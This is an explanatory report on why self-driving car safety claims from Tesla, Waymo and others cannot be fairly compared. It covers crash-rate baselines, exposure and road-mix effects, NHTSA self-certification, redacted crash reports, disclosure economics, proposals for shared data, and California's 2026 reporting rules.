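# Independent testing of self-driving cars: why common public criteria are lacking and what has been proposed

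## What self-driving companies claim and what a fair comparison needs

A self-driving car uses software to do some or all of the driving. Several companies sell or operate such cars, and each chooses what safety evidence to publish. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, says they are "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". Tesla publishes the miles its customers' cars travel per crash. By November 2026 it was advertising nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers have, according to the newsletter writer Motorhead (2026) in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*. General Motors has claimed zero at-fault crashes over 700 million hands-free miles with its Super Cruise system. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, a critique from November 2025, Philip Koopman repeats the General Motors figure but warns that at-fault crashes are not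 the same as crashes.

Readers cannot rank these numbers because the companies measure safety differently. Waymo's research gives most weight to serious injuries, Tesla counts airbag deployments, and General Motors leaves out every crash it blames on somebody else. In July 2026, Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* reported that inconsistent methods had left the field without a common measure, and that Waymo voluntarily discloses the mileage behind its crash reports while other companies do not. RAND's *The New AV Challenge* (2018), a commentary by the policy analyst Marjory Blumenthal, had already criticized developers for announcing test miles without disclosing the weather, the traffic or the time of day.

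### Who is driving

An automated driving system does the whole driving task within stated conditions, with no person supervising. SAE International, an engineering body, rates driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5 and places these systems at Levels 3 to 5. A Waymo taxi with an empty driver's seat is an example. Driver assistance (Level 2) steers and controls speed while a person watches the road and stands ready to take over. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is driver assistance despite its name, and Tesla warns in fine print quoted by Carrier Management (2026) that its features "do not make the vehicle autonomous". The level shows who is responsible for watching the road, not how capable the system is, so a Level 2 system may handle harder streets than a Level 4 one.

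Any comparison also depends on operating domain and exposure. An operating domain is the set of places, roads, speeds, weather and hours for which a developer designs a system. A taxi service, for example, might cover one city's streets and stop running when it snows. Exposure is the amount of driving that a count of events covers, usually measured in vehicle miles. Two crashes in 10,000 miles is a rate 1,000 times as high as two crashes in 10 million miles.

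A supervised car's crash rate depends on both the software and the driver, so the published rate alone does not show how much each contributes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and the driver catches all but one in 500. Leaving aside crashes that other people cause, the car will crash once every 5 million miles. With a drowsier driver who misses one mistake in 100, the same software will crash once every million miles. With no driver, it will crash once every 10,000 miles.

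In *Article 39*, the evidence file it used to seek exemptions from European rules, Tesla itself attributes its low collision rates to the software, the driver's ability to take over and the camera that monitors the driver's attention. It writes that judging FSD on its manoeuvres alone would be "a fundamental mischaracterization of its safety design". This is a reasonable defence of a driver-assistance product, but it also means that the collision rates cannot show how FSD would perform unsupervised.

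It can be hard to tell who was driving even when no one was in the front seat. Motorhead found five crash reports on Tesla's robotaxis in which a remote operator was steering at the time, though Tesla had reported the automated system as engaged.

### Tesla's comparison, choice by choice

Tesla counts a crash as a "major collision" if it sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint, and as a "minor collision" if it sets off none but changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Tesla counts these crashes regardless of fault, which Koopman considers a strength of the method. The definitions suit crashes between vehicles better than crashes with pedestrians. A 1,900 kg car that hits an 80 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h slows by about 2 km/h, so a serious crash of this kind can fall outside both categories.

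Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before impact. Tesla says this allows for the time drivers need to notice a hazard and take over, and keeps FSD crashes from being left out because the software switched off at the last moment. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, uses 30 seconds in its crash-reporting order. A crash ten seconds after the driver takes over would therefore fall within NHTSA's window, but Tesla counts it as manual driving. Manual driving accounts for so many more crashes that adding a few hardly changes its total, while removing them noticeably lowers FSD's.

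The choice of human baseline changes the result most. In July 2026, Tesla's figures for the United States were one major collision per 5.5 million miles on FSD and one per 2.2 million miles in hand-driven Teslas with active safety features such as automatic braking, according to *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Tesla estimated one per 660,000 miles for American drivers in general, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. FSD looks about eight times better when compared with the general public, and two and a half times better when compared with other Teslas that have the same safety equipment.

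Tesla calculates the public figure by dividing all the miles that Americans drive by the estimated number of vehicles in crashes where a tow truck removed at least one passenger car. Many of these crashes don't set off an airbag, so they count against human drivers but would not count against FSD. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal point out that federal data include a separate airbag category that Tesla could have used. Researchers interviewed by Reuters raised the same objection, according to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026), and Tesla did not respond to requests for comment. Electrek's *Tesla's own AI trainers don't trust 'Full Self-Driving' or its safety stats*, a summary of the Reuters investigation, puts the resulting inflation at a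 factor of three.

The average American car is also more than 12 years old and lacks equipment that every new Tesla has. Koopman likens comparing the two to a school boasting about its graduates' fitness because they can outrun the general population, including people in nursing homes.

Road type matters almost as much. In the ten months of 2025 that the European file covers, FSD did 63% of its North American miles on highways, compared with 46% for hand-driven Teslas with active safety. Those hand-driven cars had 0.21 major collisions per million miles on highways and 1.00 on local streets, so a driver who keeps to highways will look nearly five times safer than one who keeps to local streets. The file gives counts for four classes of road, so the comparison can be corrected for this. If the hand-driven Teslas had driven the same miles as FSD on each class of road, at their own crash rates,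 they would have had about 752 major collisions, compared with FSD's 382.

| Comparison group | Figures from | Miles per major collision in that group | FSD's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US drivers, Tesla's estimate | February and July 2026 | 660,000 | 8.3 times |
| Older Teslas without active safety, hand-driven | January to October 2025 | 850,000 | 5.9 times |
| Teslas with active safety, hand-driven | January to October 2025 | 2.0 million | 2.5 times |
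| The same cars, on FSD's mix of roads | January to October 2025 | 2.5 million | 2.0 times |

Tesla's defence relies on the lower half of this table. It calls the comparison within its own fleet the most direct and statistically valid one, since the same sensors record every crash on both sides. It argues that the national average only reinforces the conclusion. It chose the tow-away sample because the alternatives fit worse. About 72% of the crashes in the broader federal sample involve property damage only, and the fatality database covers only fatal crashes. Tesla also notes that some of the errors put it at a disadvantage, because human drivers leave many crashes unreported (NHTSA estimates 60% of those with only property damage and 32% of those with injuries), which makes the public look safer than it is.

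The first part of that defence is sound, and Koopman agrees that the comparison that matters is between driving with FSD on and driving with FSD off. The second part is harder to accept, because Tesla derived some of the national figures from its own data. Federal sources do not separate highway from other driving as Tesla does, so the company applied the proportions from its manually driven fleet to the national rate. It estimated the national rate of minor collisions the same way.

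The remaining factor of two is not a clean measurement of FSD either. Tesla states that it cannot adjust its fleet data for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that drivers may choose to engage FSD when driving is easy. Koopman cites reports that the system shuts off in sun glare, which means those risky miles count as manual driving. The FSD group includes only cars with Tesla's Hardware 4 computer, while the manual group has no such limit, and people who pay for FSD may drive differently from people who don't. These differences could account for some or most of the gap. The data support only the conclusion that attentive owners using FSD, on the roads and in the weather where they chose to use it, had about half as many airbag crashes as other Tesla drivers on similar classes of road.

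### Four mismatches

Tesla's case is an example of a wider problem. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that people treat records collected for monitoring or legal compliance as if they were designed to compare systems. Even accurate records can fail to support such a comparison, and the paper describes four ways this happens.

Sometimes a statistic measures something other than the ability claimed, a problem Lin and colleagues call construct mismatch. California's disengagement reports list the occasions when a test car went from automated to manual control, but a cautious test driver produces more of them than a bold one. Both the industry's marketers and its critics make this mistake. Fortune (2026) divided an estimated 800,000 miles driven by Tesla's robotaxis in Austin by their 14 crashes and got one crash per 57,000 miles. It compared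 this with Tesla's figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles for an ordinary driver and found the robotaxis four times worse. Against a different baseline, of one crash per 500,000 miles, they came out eight times worse. But Tesla counts a minor collision only if the impact changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h, while the crash reports that companies send to NHTSA include much gentler contacts. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, studied Waymo's reports, it discarded roughly a quarter of them because they were duplicates, happened off public roads or were too slight for a police report. Both of Fortune's ratios are therefore probably too high, but nobody can work out by how much from the totals.

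Exposure mismatch arises when crashes are counted without knowing how much driving produced them. NHTSA collects crash reports but not miles driven, and it says its data are not adjusted for exposure. A large fleet can therefore look more dangerous than a small one just because it drives more. Tesla's website, as quoted by members of an owners' forum in a thread started by the user REM, says that its cars report crashes automatically, while other manufacturers often learn of a crash only when a customer complains or sues. If so, even the crash counts are not comparable.

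Safety comparisons are unreliable when they cover too few miles. Tesla's July figures for Europe included six collisions in 23.8 million kilometres off the highway, which it presented as 2.8 times safer than manual driving. With only six collisions, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3 to 7.6, even if the manual rate is exact. EV Wire reports that Tesla's overall European ratio fell from 5.2 to 4.1 as the distance grew from 65 to 102 million kilometres. According to RAND's commentary, firm conclusions require hundreds of millions of miles or more.

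Of these problems, domain mismatch most easily reverses a ranking. Suppose two taxi companies, Alder and Birch, have each driven 10 million driverless miles, Alder mostly downtown among cyclists and delivery vans, and Birch mostly in the suburbs.

| | Alder: miles | Alder: crashes | Alder: per million miles | Birch: miles | Birch: crashes | Birch: per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
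| Downtown | 8 million | 32 | 4.0 | 2 million | 12 | 6.0 |
| Suburbs | 2 million | 2 | 1.0 | 8 million | 12 | 1.5 |
| Total | 10 million | 34 | 3.4 | 10 million | 24 | 2.4 |

Alder crashes a third less often than Birch on both kinds of street, yet its overall crash rate is about 40% higher. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A fair comparison applies the same mix of streets to both. On an even split of downtown and suburban miles, Alder would have 2.5 crashes per million miles and Birch 3.75. But separating the streets leaves fewer crashes in each group, and Alder's suburban rate is based on only two, too few to prove much. If Birch had never driven downtown, we couldn't calculate how it would do there.

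The same effect can appear within one company. Motorhead reports that the non-highway share of FSD's miles rose from 36% to 42% in about a year, and interprets the fall in miles per collision as a loss of safety. Part of that fall comes from the change in road mix, which alone would reduce the distance between major collisions by about 6% if crash rates on each type of road stayed at their 2025 levels.

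The last mismatch concerns who produces the evidence. An operator decides which events its cars log and how to classify them, and it has a stake in the results. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received data because the impact destroyed the equipment that sends it. Such gaps affect both FSD and hand-driven Teslas, so they may partly cancel out when Tesla compares the two, but not when it compares its cars with a national average that investigators compile from police reports. Outsiders have trouble checking Tesla's data because it is the only reporting company that routinely redacts the details of its crash reports to NHTSA. Lin and colleagues do not conclude that operators should stay out of the analysis, since Waymo's own mileage data made serious study of its taxis possible. But the party with the best access is seldom the most independent, and Lin and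 colleagues see no way to remove that tension entirely.

### An evaluation contract

They propose an "evaluation contract", a written statement of what a comparison assumes, which the evaluator settles before reading the data. It starts with the claim and works back to the evidence needed to support it. Suppose Alder wants to say that its taxis are safer than Birch's. It would first have to define "safer", perhaps as fewer crashes with injuries, and show that its crash records measure that. It would state the exposure in driverless miles on public roads. It would also name the domain, say downtown and suburban streets in dry weather, and make no claim about snow. Both companies would document how their cars detect a crash and who classifies it. They would also record who may see the raw logs, who picked the baseline, and whether an outsider can repeat the calculation.

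Lin and colleagues add that much of this has to happen before a system goes into service, because a company that never logged the weather cannot recover those records later. They suggest outside audits, independent replication and controlled access to data to reduce the problem of self-interest.

The contract is a list of questions that its inventors describe as conceptual. It has no formula and no threshold for how closely two domains must match, and it gives a company with a flattering number no reason to sign. It is still useful for identifying what is missing from a safety claim. Tesla's European file would meet much of it because the file includes definitions, miles by class of road and acknowledged gaps. The headline claim of nine times fewer collisions would fail the first question because the ratio compares counts of different events.

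### Safe enough, safer than people, better than a rival

Much of the confusion in public debate comes from conflating three questions. One is whether a system is safe enough, which depends on how much harm, and of which kinds, someone decides is acceptable. Koopman notes that a good overall crash rate does not settle this, since regulators can still demand a recall over a single dangerous behavior, as has already happened with FSD. In the United States, the manufacturer decides first, because it certifies its own vehicles.

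Whether a system is safer than people depends on which drivers and cars it is compared with. An owner deciding whether to use FSD needs a comparison with the same car driven by hand, which favors FSD by a factor of about two before adjusting for its easier miles. A city considering driverless taxis needs a comparison with the traffic they would replace on its own streets. The result also depends on the severity of the crashes counted. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's taxis had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but 68% fewer police-reportable crashes.

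Whether one system is better than a rival's is the hardest of the three questions to answer from published figures, because good results against human drivers are not enough to rank two systems. In November 2025 Koopman compared Tesla's claim of a 5.9-fold advantage in major collisions with Waymo's claim of a 4.8-fold advantage in airbag crashes. Tesla's higher figure came from highway driving with an owner at the wheel to catch mistakes, and it used a looser definition of a crash and an ageing national fleet as the benchmark. Waymo's figure came from taxis with no driver to catch mistakes, and it used a more carefully matched human benchmark. Neither company publishes enough data for an evaluator to rank the two systems, which would require counting both systems' crashes under one definition and on the same kinds of street, and accounting for the crashes that Tesla's drivers prevented.

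## Why no common test exists: law, secrecy and incentives

No federal law requires either company to supply that data, or to show that its software can drive before carrying passengers. The federal government sets standards for vehicles, while the states license drivers and write the traffic laws, as the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) explains. NHTSA classes driving software as vehicle equipment, so it doesn't have to pass the road test required of a new human driver. States can't easily fill the gap, because federal law limits the vehicle standards they may set. By June 2025, 34 states had passed laws on automated vehicles, and their permit rules differ.

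### How manufacturers certify their own cars

Under self-certification, NHTSA sets safety standards, and each manufacturer checks its own vehicles against them and declares that they comply. It can then sell them without government approval. NHTSA can later test a vehicle or question the company, and can require a recall if it finds a breach of a standard or a defect that creates an unreasonable risk.

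Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi designed without a steering wheel or pedals, shows how little of this process outsiders can see. Tesla says the car meets the federal standards. NHTSA sent the company 21 questions about it. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of Tesla's answers contained no information.

Even a full set of answers would reveal little about how the car drives. Federal standards cover crash avoidance (brakes, mirrors, lights), protection in a crash (seat belts, airbags) and survival afterwards. Many specify hardware from the 1970s or 1980s, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). The standard closest to driving behaviour is a 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking. No standard sets a pass mark for merging, yielding to a cyclist or obeying a police officer's hand signals.

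A company that adds driverless software to an ordinary car, with its steering wheel and mirrors still in place, can meet every standard without any official examining the software. But Zoox, whose robotaxi has no manual controls, needed a federal exemption before it could charge for rides. NHTSA granted the exemption in July 2026, for up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years (*Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*). The agency is also rewriting its rules on windshield wipers and defrosters to exclude cars in which nobody needs to see out.

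NHTSA's reasons for not writing a driving standard are partly legal. A federal standard must specify an aspect of performance, set a minimum for it, and include a test that gives the same result when repeated. Stopping distance meets these requirements easily. A standard for driving across a city would have to specify which situations to test, how many failures to allow, and whether the result still counts after a software update. When NHTSA (2020) asked for public comment on a safety framework for automated driving, it warned that a premature standard might measure the wrong thing and create a false sense of security.

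Its cautionary example was a 1970s NHTSA rule that required heavy trucks to stop in much shorter distances than existing models could, without locking their wheels. Manufacturers had to fit stronger brakes and early antilock computers, which proved unreliable. Some trucks lost their brakes entirely, and a federal appeals court struck down the requirements. By contrast, NHTSA waited before requiring electronic stability control, which helps a driver keep a skidding car on course. The first manufacturers had installed it by 1995, and 29% of 2006 models had it before NHTSA proposed to make it compulsory.

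Those precedents justify caution about mandating a technology that does not yet work. They are a weaker reason to go without a test once companies are carrying paying passengers, because a test can be limited to cars that already have the software. NHTSA described such an "if-equipped" standard in a 2020 framework. Almost five years later it was still analysing the comments on that framework, and it did not begin work on performance requirements for automated driving until March 2026.

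In the meantime, NHTSA has relied on its power over defects, which requires no driving standard but requires evidence that something is wrong. That evidence usually comes from a crash, a complaint or a news report. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), its follow-up of reported crashes contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026. Companies nearly always carry out a recall before the agency orders one. The agency's April 2026 order to recall a set of Chinese-made airbag inflators was its first in decades, according to the law firm Sidley. According to *Research and Rulemaking Activities*, NHTSA's report to Congress, Jonathan Morrison, who became head of the agency in September 2025, has said that it should lead rather than wait for problems.

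For example, an investigation may establish that one fleet drives past stopped school buses, but it does not show whether that fleet is better or worse than another. NHTSA does not try to compare fleets. In May 2026 it rejected requests to add mileage and independent verification to its crash-reporting order. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as an early-warning mechanism, not a program designed to support "apples-to-apples" scorecards.

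### Two experiments in asking nicely

NHTSA's 2017 guidance invited each developer to publish a "voluntary safety self-assessment" describing how it dealt with 12 topics, including operating domain, testing methods, cybersecurity and behaviour after a crash. The agency presented these documents as a way for companies to show their approach to safety without revealing proprietary technology. It did not require crash rates or mileage and set no pass mark, so a company could cover all 12 topics without giving readers anything to compare.

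By June 2020, NHTSA had counted 23 published assessments, which it called a significant portion of the industry. Cathy Chase, president of the lobby group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, said that at least 80 companies were testing but only 20 had submitted assessments, according to VentureBeat's *U.S. NHTSA opens AV TEST autonomous vehicle tracking program to all stakeholders* (2021). She called the reliance on voluntary action "a recipe for disaster" and noted that federal crash investigators had also criticised it.

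Few companies have joined since. By July 2025 the total had reached 33, and 27 of the assessments were public, according to the Congressional Research Service. NHTSA is now replacing the 2017 guidance chapter by chapter, as it explains in *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*.

The second experiment was a website called AV TEST (Automated Vehicle Transparency and Engagement for Safe Testing), which NHTSA announced in June 2020 and launched that September. NHTSA asked companies and state governments where testing was taking place, how often and on which routes, and how many vehicles of what types were involved. The site showed the answers on a map. NHTSA did not ask how many crashes had happened or how often a safety driver had taken over.

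Nine companies and nine states took part in the pilot. In January 2021, NHTSA's *U.S. Department of Transportation Announces Expansion of AV TEST Initiative* reported 52 participating companies, governments and associations. VentureBeat reported that Tesla, Baidu, Pony.ai and Amazon were among those that had declined to take part. The 2020 *CAS Formal Comment* from the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, was headed "NHTSA Fails the AV Test".

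The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers, asked NHTSA to make reporting compulsory and to include safety data. NHTSA replied that both changes were outside the project's scope, according to FreightWaves' *NHTSA rejects call to make AV test reporting mandatory*. Yet NHTSA's own 2021 announcement had promised data on "safety performance". The truckers also noted that NHTSA already had the power to demand such information, since it was requiring crash reports under a separate order.

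Participation in AV TEST grew to 19 states and 38 companies and other bodies, and federal officials renewed permission for its data collection in July 2023, according to OMB.report's *Automated Vehicle Transparency & Engagement for Safe Testing (AV TEST) Initiative*. The Congressional Research Service still listed it as an active program in 2025. But its map of test sites contains no information for judging how well the cars drive.

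### Trade secrets and blacked-out reports

Some of the missing information is in government files. Companies give regulators far more than they publish, then ask the regulators to keep it confidential.

In January 2022, Waymo sued California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in Sacramento to stop it from releasing the full text of the company's application to run driverless cars and related correspondence. Someone had requested these documents under the state's public-records law. The DMV had released them with passages that Waymo had blacked out, and the requester had challenged the redactions. The passages covered matters such as how the company handles emergencies, how its cars cope with steep hills and tight curves, and how it analyses crashes.

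Waymo argued that the records contained trade secrets that rivals could use without paying to develop them, and that releasing them would discourage companies from investing in California. The case for disclosure was that records held by a state agency are public unless an exemption applies, and that people who share the streets with driverless cars have an interest in knowing how the operator plans for failures. The court granted Waymo an injunction that February. Waymo is more open than its rivals about mileage and crashes, but it would not reveal how it achieves those results.

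Tesla has defended a broader kind of secrecy. Federal rules let a company give NHTSA a complete document and a public version that omits whatever the company considers confidential. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), filed during a federal audit, cites Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Tesla used similar claims to black out the narrative descriptions of what happened in its crash reports.

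The Washington Post sued NHTSA under the same act to obtain the missing details. Tesla opposed the request, arguing that competitors could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, according to The Drive's *Elon Musk's Tesla Cries Competitive Harm Over Self-Driving Crash Data Disclosure*. Buyers and city officials would want the data for much the same purpose. NHTSA sided with Tesla in court, although it tells companies that most of the information in these reports is of a kind already publicly available in police records, and it restricts what they may claim as confidential.

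In April 2026 a federal judge in Washington ruled mostly for Tesla and NHTSA. The judge found that crash narratives and hardware and software version numbers were confidential because releasing them would harm Tesla competitively, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). The ruling did not depend on how useful the records would be to others. NHTSA had not shown that releasing data on the operating domain would cause harm, so that part of the dispute remained open.

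By May, Tesla had restored the redacted narratives for all 17 of its robotaxi crashes, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. Its rivals had not redacted all of theirs, which weakens the claim that publishing narratives does serious commercial damage. The narratives also matter for safety analysis. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that they revealed crashes that happened with a remote operator at the controls.

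Tesla still redacts its reports on driver assistance, which covers far more cars. After a Tesla crossed a highway median in New Jersey and killed a man, the company told NHTSA that the system was on but blacked out the details (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*). Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two more deaths in which Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes, again with the explanation redacted, and adds that the Dutch authorities' file on the system is also sealed. European regulators examine cars before they go on sale, so the Dutch case suggests that government approval alone would not make test results public.

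### Does silence give a company away?

Some economists would expect competition to solve this problem. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why a company with a good product should disclose its quality even if no law requires it, and why its rivals should then have to do the same.

Suppose five taxi companies have 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 crashes per million miles. Riders know that these are the five rates but not which company has which. If no company publishes its rate, riders assume the average, 3, for each. The two safest companies therefore gain by publishing. The other three average 4, so the company with 3 crashes publishes too. The company with 4 does the same, because riders would otherwise assume 4.5. Riders can then work out the last company's rate even if it stays silent. Economists call this process unravelling.

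If the industry worked that way, an official test would be unnecessary. Waymo fits the first step, since it has a large driverless fleet and favourable results and publishes its mileage. Most of its rivals have not followed. Each of the argument's premises fails at least partly for self-driving cars.

The unravelling argument assumes that companies know their own quality. Serious crashes are so rare that a company with a small fleet can operate for years without learning its true crash rate, as Tesla's six European collisions showed. A company may therefore be silent because it has nothing reliable to report, and riders can't tell it from a company that is hiding bad results. In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed that this possibility is enough to stop the unravelling.

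Disclosure must also do a company no harm. If publishing loses a company as much business as 1.2 extra crashes per million miles would, the two safest companies in the example still publish, but the one with 3 crashes does not. Riders will then assume it has 4, like the worst company on the list, but that hurts it less than publishing would. In practice, the harms include lawsuits, hostile headlines and help to competitors. They may be smaller than companies claim, but a manager who believes in them still has a reason not to publish.

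Grossman and Milgrom also assumed that a company can withhold a fact but cannot misstate it, because someone can check. A court or regulator could punish an outright false crash count, but nobody routinely audits developers' published mileage or how they classify crashes. NHTSA compares crash reports with police records and news coverage, which helps it find missing reports but does not verify mileage.

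The premise that the audience notices when a company withholds information fits self-driving companies worst. They publish plenty of figures, and a reader who sees "nine times fewer major collisions" may not realise that the driverless mileage is missing. A company can always find some number that looks good, so it loses little by withholding the comparable one.

Even people who pay attention to safety may be unable to act on their concerns. A rider can choose another taxi, if the city has one, but a pedestrian cannot choose which company's car is approaching. Much of the risk falls on people who are not customers, so their distrust does not directly reduce any company's sales.

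Tesla's robotaxi crash reports are a rare case in which information a company had withheld later became public. Electrek, often a harsh critic of Tesla, concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most of the 17 crashes, though it found a few concerning. Readers who assumed the worst from the redactions, as the theory implies they should, would have been largely wrong. Tesla had concealed some information that helped its case, perhaps out of a general habit of secrecy.

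### Who pays for a test, and who keeps the results

If competition will not produce disclosure, somebody has to organise and fund it. A credible public test would help riders, insurers, city governments and every developer that scored well, but none could keep the benefit to itself. A developer that paid for the test would risk coming second, and if it came first, its rivals could say it had bought the result. If the contract left the developer in control of the data, it could withhold a bad score.

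The groups involved disagree about who should certify self-driving cars. ITS America, a transport technology association, surveyed opinion across the industry in its *Automated Vehicle Standing Advisory Committee Cross Industry Report* (2021). Insurers favoured certification by the federal government. Cities and counties wanted the manufacturer, the government and an outside testing organisation to share the task, and researchers preferred self-certification administered by the federal government, with a third-party check. Carmakers were willing to give data to NHTSA, but cities did not want test cars on their streets unless the cities also received enough data to judge safety under local conditions.

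Public funding has so far been modest. In July 2026 NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million consortium with an affiliate of SAE International to gather data for the first performance standards, not to test vehicles. Basic data formats are also missing. The *North American CAV Performance Data Standard* (2026), a paper published by SAE, describes much of the existing data on connected and automated vehicles as fragmented, inconsistently formatted and hard to reuse.

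*Mutual Benefit* (Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies testing on public roads should have to share safety data through a trusted entity. The data would include detailed information about ordinary driving, and more about crashes, near-crashes and disengagements. Current federal reports cover only crashes, so this would give evaluators much of the data they lack.

Goedicke and colleagues base their case on research ethics. They argue that a company testing a car in traffic is experimenting on people who never agreed to take part. In medicine, researchers would need the subjects' consent or, where patients are unconscious, a review board's approval along with public consultation and disclosure. Because a pedestrian can't sign a form for every passing car, they argue that public authorities must consent on the community's behalf, which the authorities can do properly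 only if they have the data. They add that the public carries the risk while companies keep most of the knowledge gained. When one company learns of a dangerous situation and doesn't disclose it, its competitors have to discover it on the road.

The analogy has limits. Goedicke and colleagues acknowledge that the federal rules on human subjects do not directly apply to most of this testing, because the government does not fund it. They also wrote about experimental deployments, but several companies now sell driverless rides as an ordinary service. The argument about who bears the risk applies to these services better than the argument about consent to an experiment, because pedestrians are exposed to the cars whether or not the deployment is experimental.

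Developers object to sharing road data, which they consider among their most valuable assets. A company that has spent years finding rare hazards would be giving its findings to competitors. Unlike raw camera recordings, records of the objects that the software recognised and the paths it predicted for them would also reveal something about the company's proprietary methods. According to the Congressional Research Service, industry critics of mandatory reporting also call it burdensome and say that it gives a misleading picture of performance.

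Burden is a weak objection to crash reports, which NHTSA estimates take about two hours each. It is a stronger objection to continuous sensor recordings, which are very large and show many faces and licence plates. Crash counts can mislead when a report omits mileage, but adding the mileage would address that better than withholding the crashes.

A trusted body could meet some of the objections by controlling who sees the data. Goedicke and colleagues draw on aviation, where American airlines contribute flight data to a shared safety program called ASIAS. Airlines cooperate largely because the program removes identifying details and does not use the data to punish them. Self-driving companies might accept similar terms, and their engineers could learn from one another's near-crashes. But to compare companies publicly, the body would have to publish results by name, and developers would then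 have the same reasons to withhold data that they have now.

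## What regulators make companies report

In the United States, California's DMV has required reports from companies testing automated cars since 2014, and NHTSA has required crash reports from across the country since 2021. Both sets of records name the companies, so readers may be tempted to use them to rank one company against another.

### Counting disengagements

Until 2026, every company with a California testing permit had to report its disengagements once a year. A disengagement was a switch out of automated mode because the technology had failed or the test driver had to take over immediately for safety. The old rule, as published in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, also required companies to report who had initiated each one (the software, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger) and how many miles each car had driven in automated mode each month. These figures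 give a simple score, miles per disengagement.

The last of these reports cover December 2024 to November 2025, when permit holders drove more than 9 million test miles, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). They leave out private roads, other states, simulation and every system below Level 3, including driver assistance such as Tesla's FSD. They also leave out driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs to run a commercial service. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators. Of those miles, the disengagement reports covered only the ones Waymo drove under its testing permits.

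The score also depends heavily on how a company tests. In an invented example, one version of the software runs into 40 doubtful moments in 20,000 miles of downtown driving and mishandles 4 of them. In 20,000 miles of suburban driving, it runs into 10 and mishandles 1. Cautious test drivers take over at every doubtful moment, while bold ones wait until the software makes a mistake.

| Miles per disengagement | Downtown | Suburbs |
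|---|---|---|
| Cautious drivers | 500 | 2,000 |
| Bold drivers | 5,000 | 20,000 |

The software is the same in all four cases, yet the best score is 40 times the worst. A rival with half as many doubtful moments and half as many mistakes would score only 1,000 if cautious drivers tested it downtown. A manager could raise the score by moving the cars to easier streets, or by telling the drivers to wait longer before intervening, which would make the testing more dangerous.

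Companies also had some choice about what to count. The definition covered takeovers that safety required. But California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the 2026 rules, describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. Two companies that read the rule differently would have reported different totals from identical tests.

The DMV says the annual reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies", and it dropped them because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". This criticism is fair when the reports are used to rank companies, but they could still give some indication of one company's progress if its routes and instructions to drivers stayed the same.

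### California's new measures

On April 28, 2026, California adopted rules that replace the single count with several. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* gives the details for test fleets, and its *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* gives them for commercial fleets.

| What companies report | Test fleets | Deployed fleets |
|---|---|---|
| Miles in automated mode | Monthly | Quarterly |
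| System failures | Monthly, if a safety driver is aboard | Quarterly, Level 3 only |
| Immobilised vehicles | Monthly, if driverless | Quarterly, Levels 4 and 5 |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Not required |
| Police notices | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Crashes | Same deadlines as federal reports | Same deadlines as federal reports |

For test fleets, the first four reports became compulsory 120 days after the rules took effect, or August 26, 2026 if counted from the day of adoption. The old series ended in November 2025, leaving a gap of almost nine months. Deployed fleets start reporting with the first full calendar quarter, July to September 2026. Police could issue notices from July 1. Robotaxi companies also answer to the state's Public Utilities Commission, whose separate requirements did not change, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty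 Deployment* (2026).

Mileage is the most useful item for comparing companies. The DMV now requires commercial services as well as test fleets to report it, and it receives crash reports from both, so it can calculate a crash rate for every company in the state. But companies report only a total for each car, not broken down by type of road, weather or time of day, so the DMV cannot adjust the rates for driving conditions. A company could also lower all its rates without falsifying its reports by sending cars around quiet streets at night, though the extra driving would cost money.

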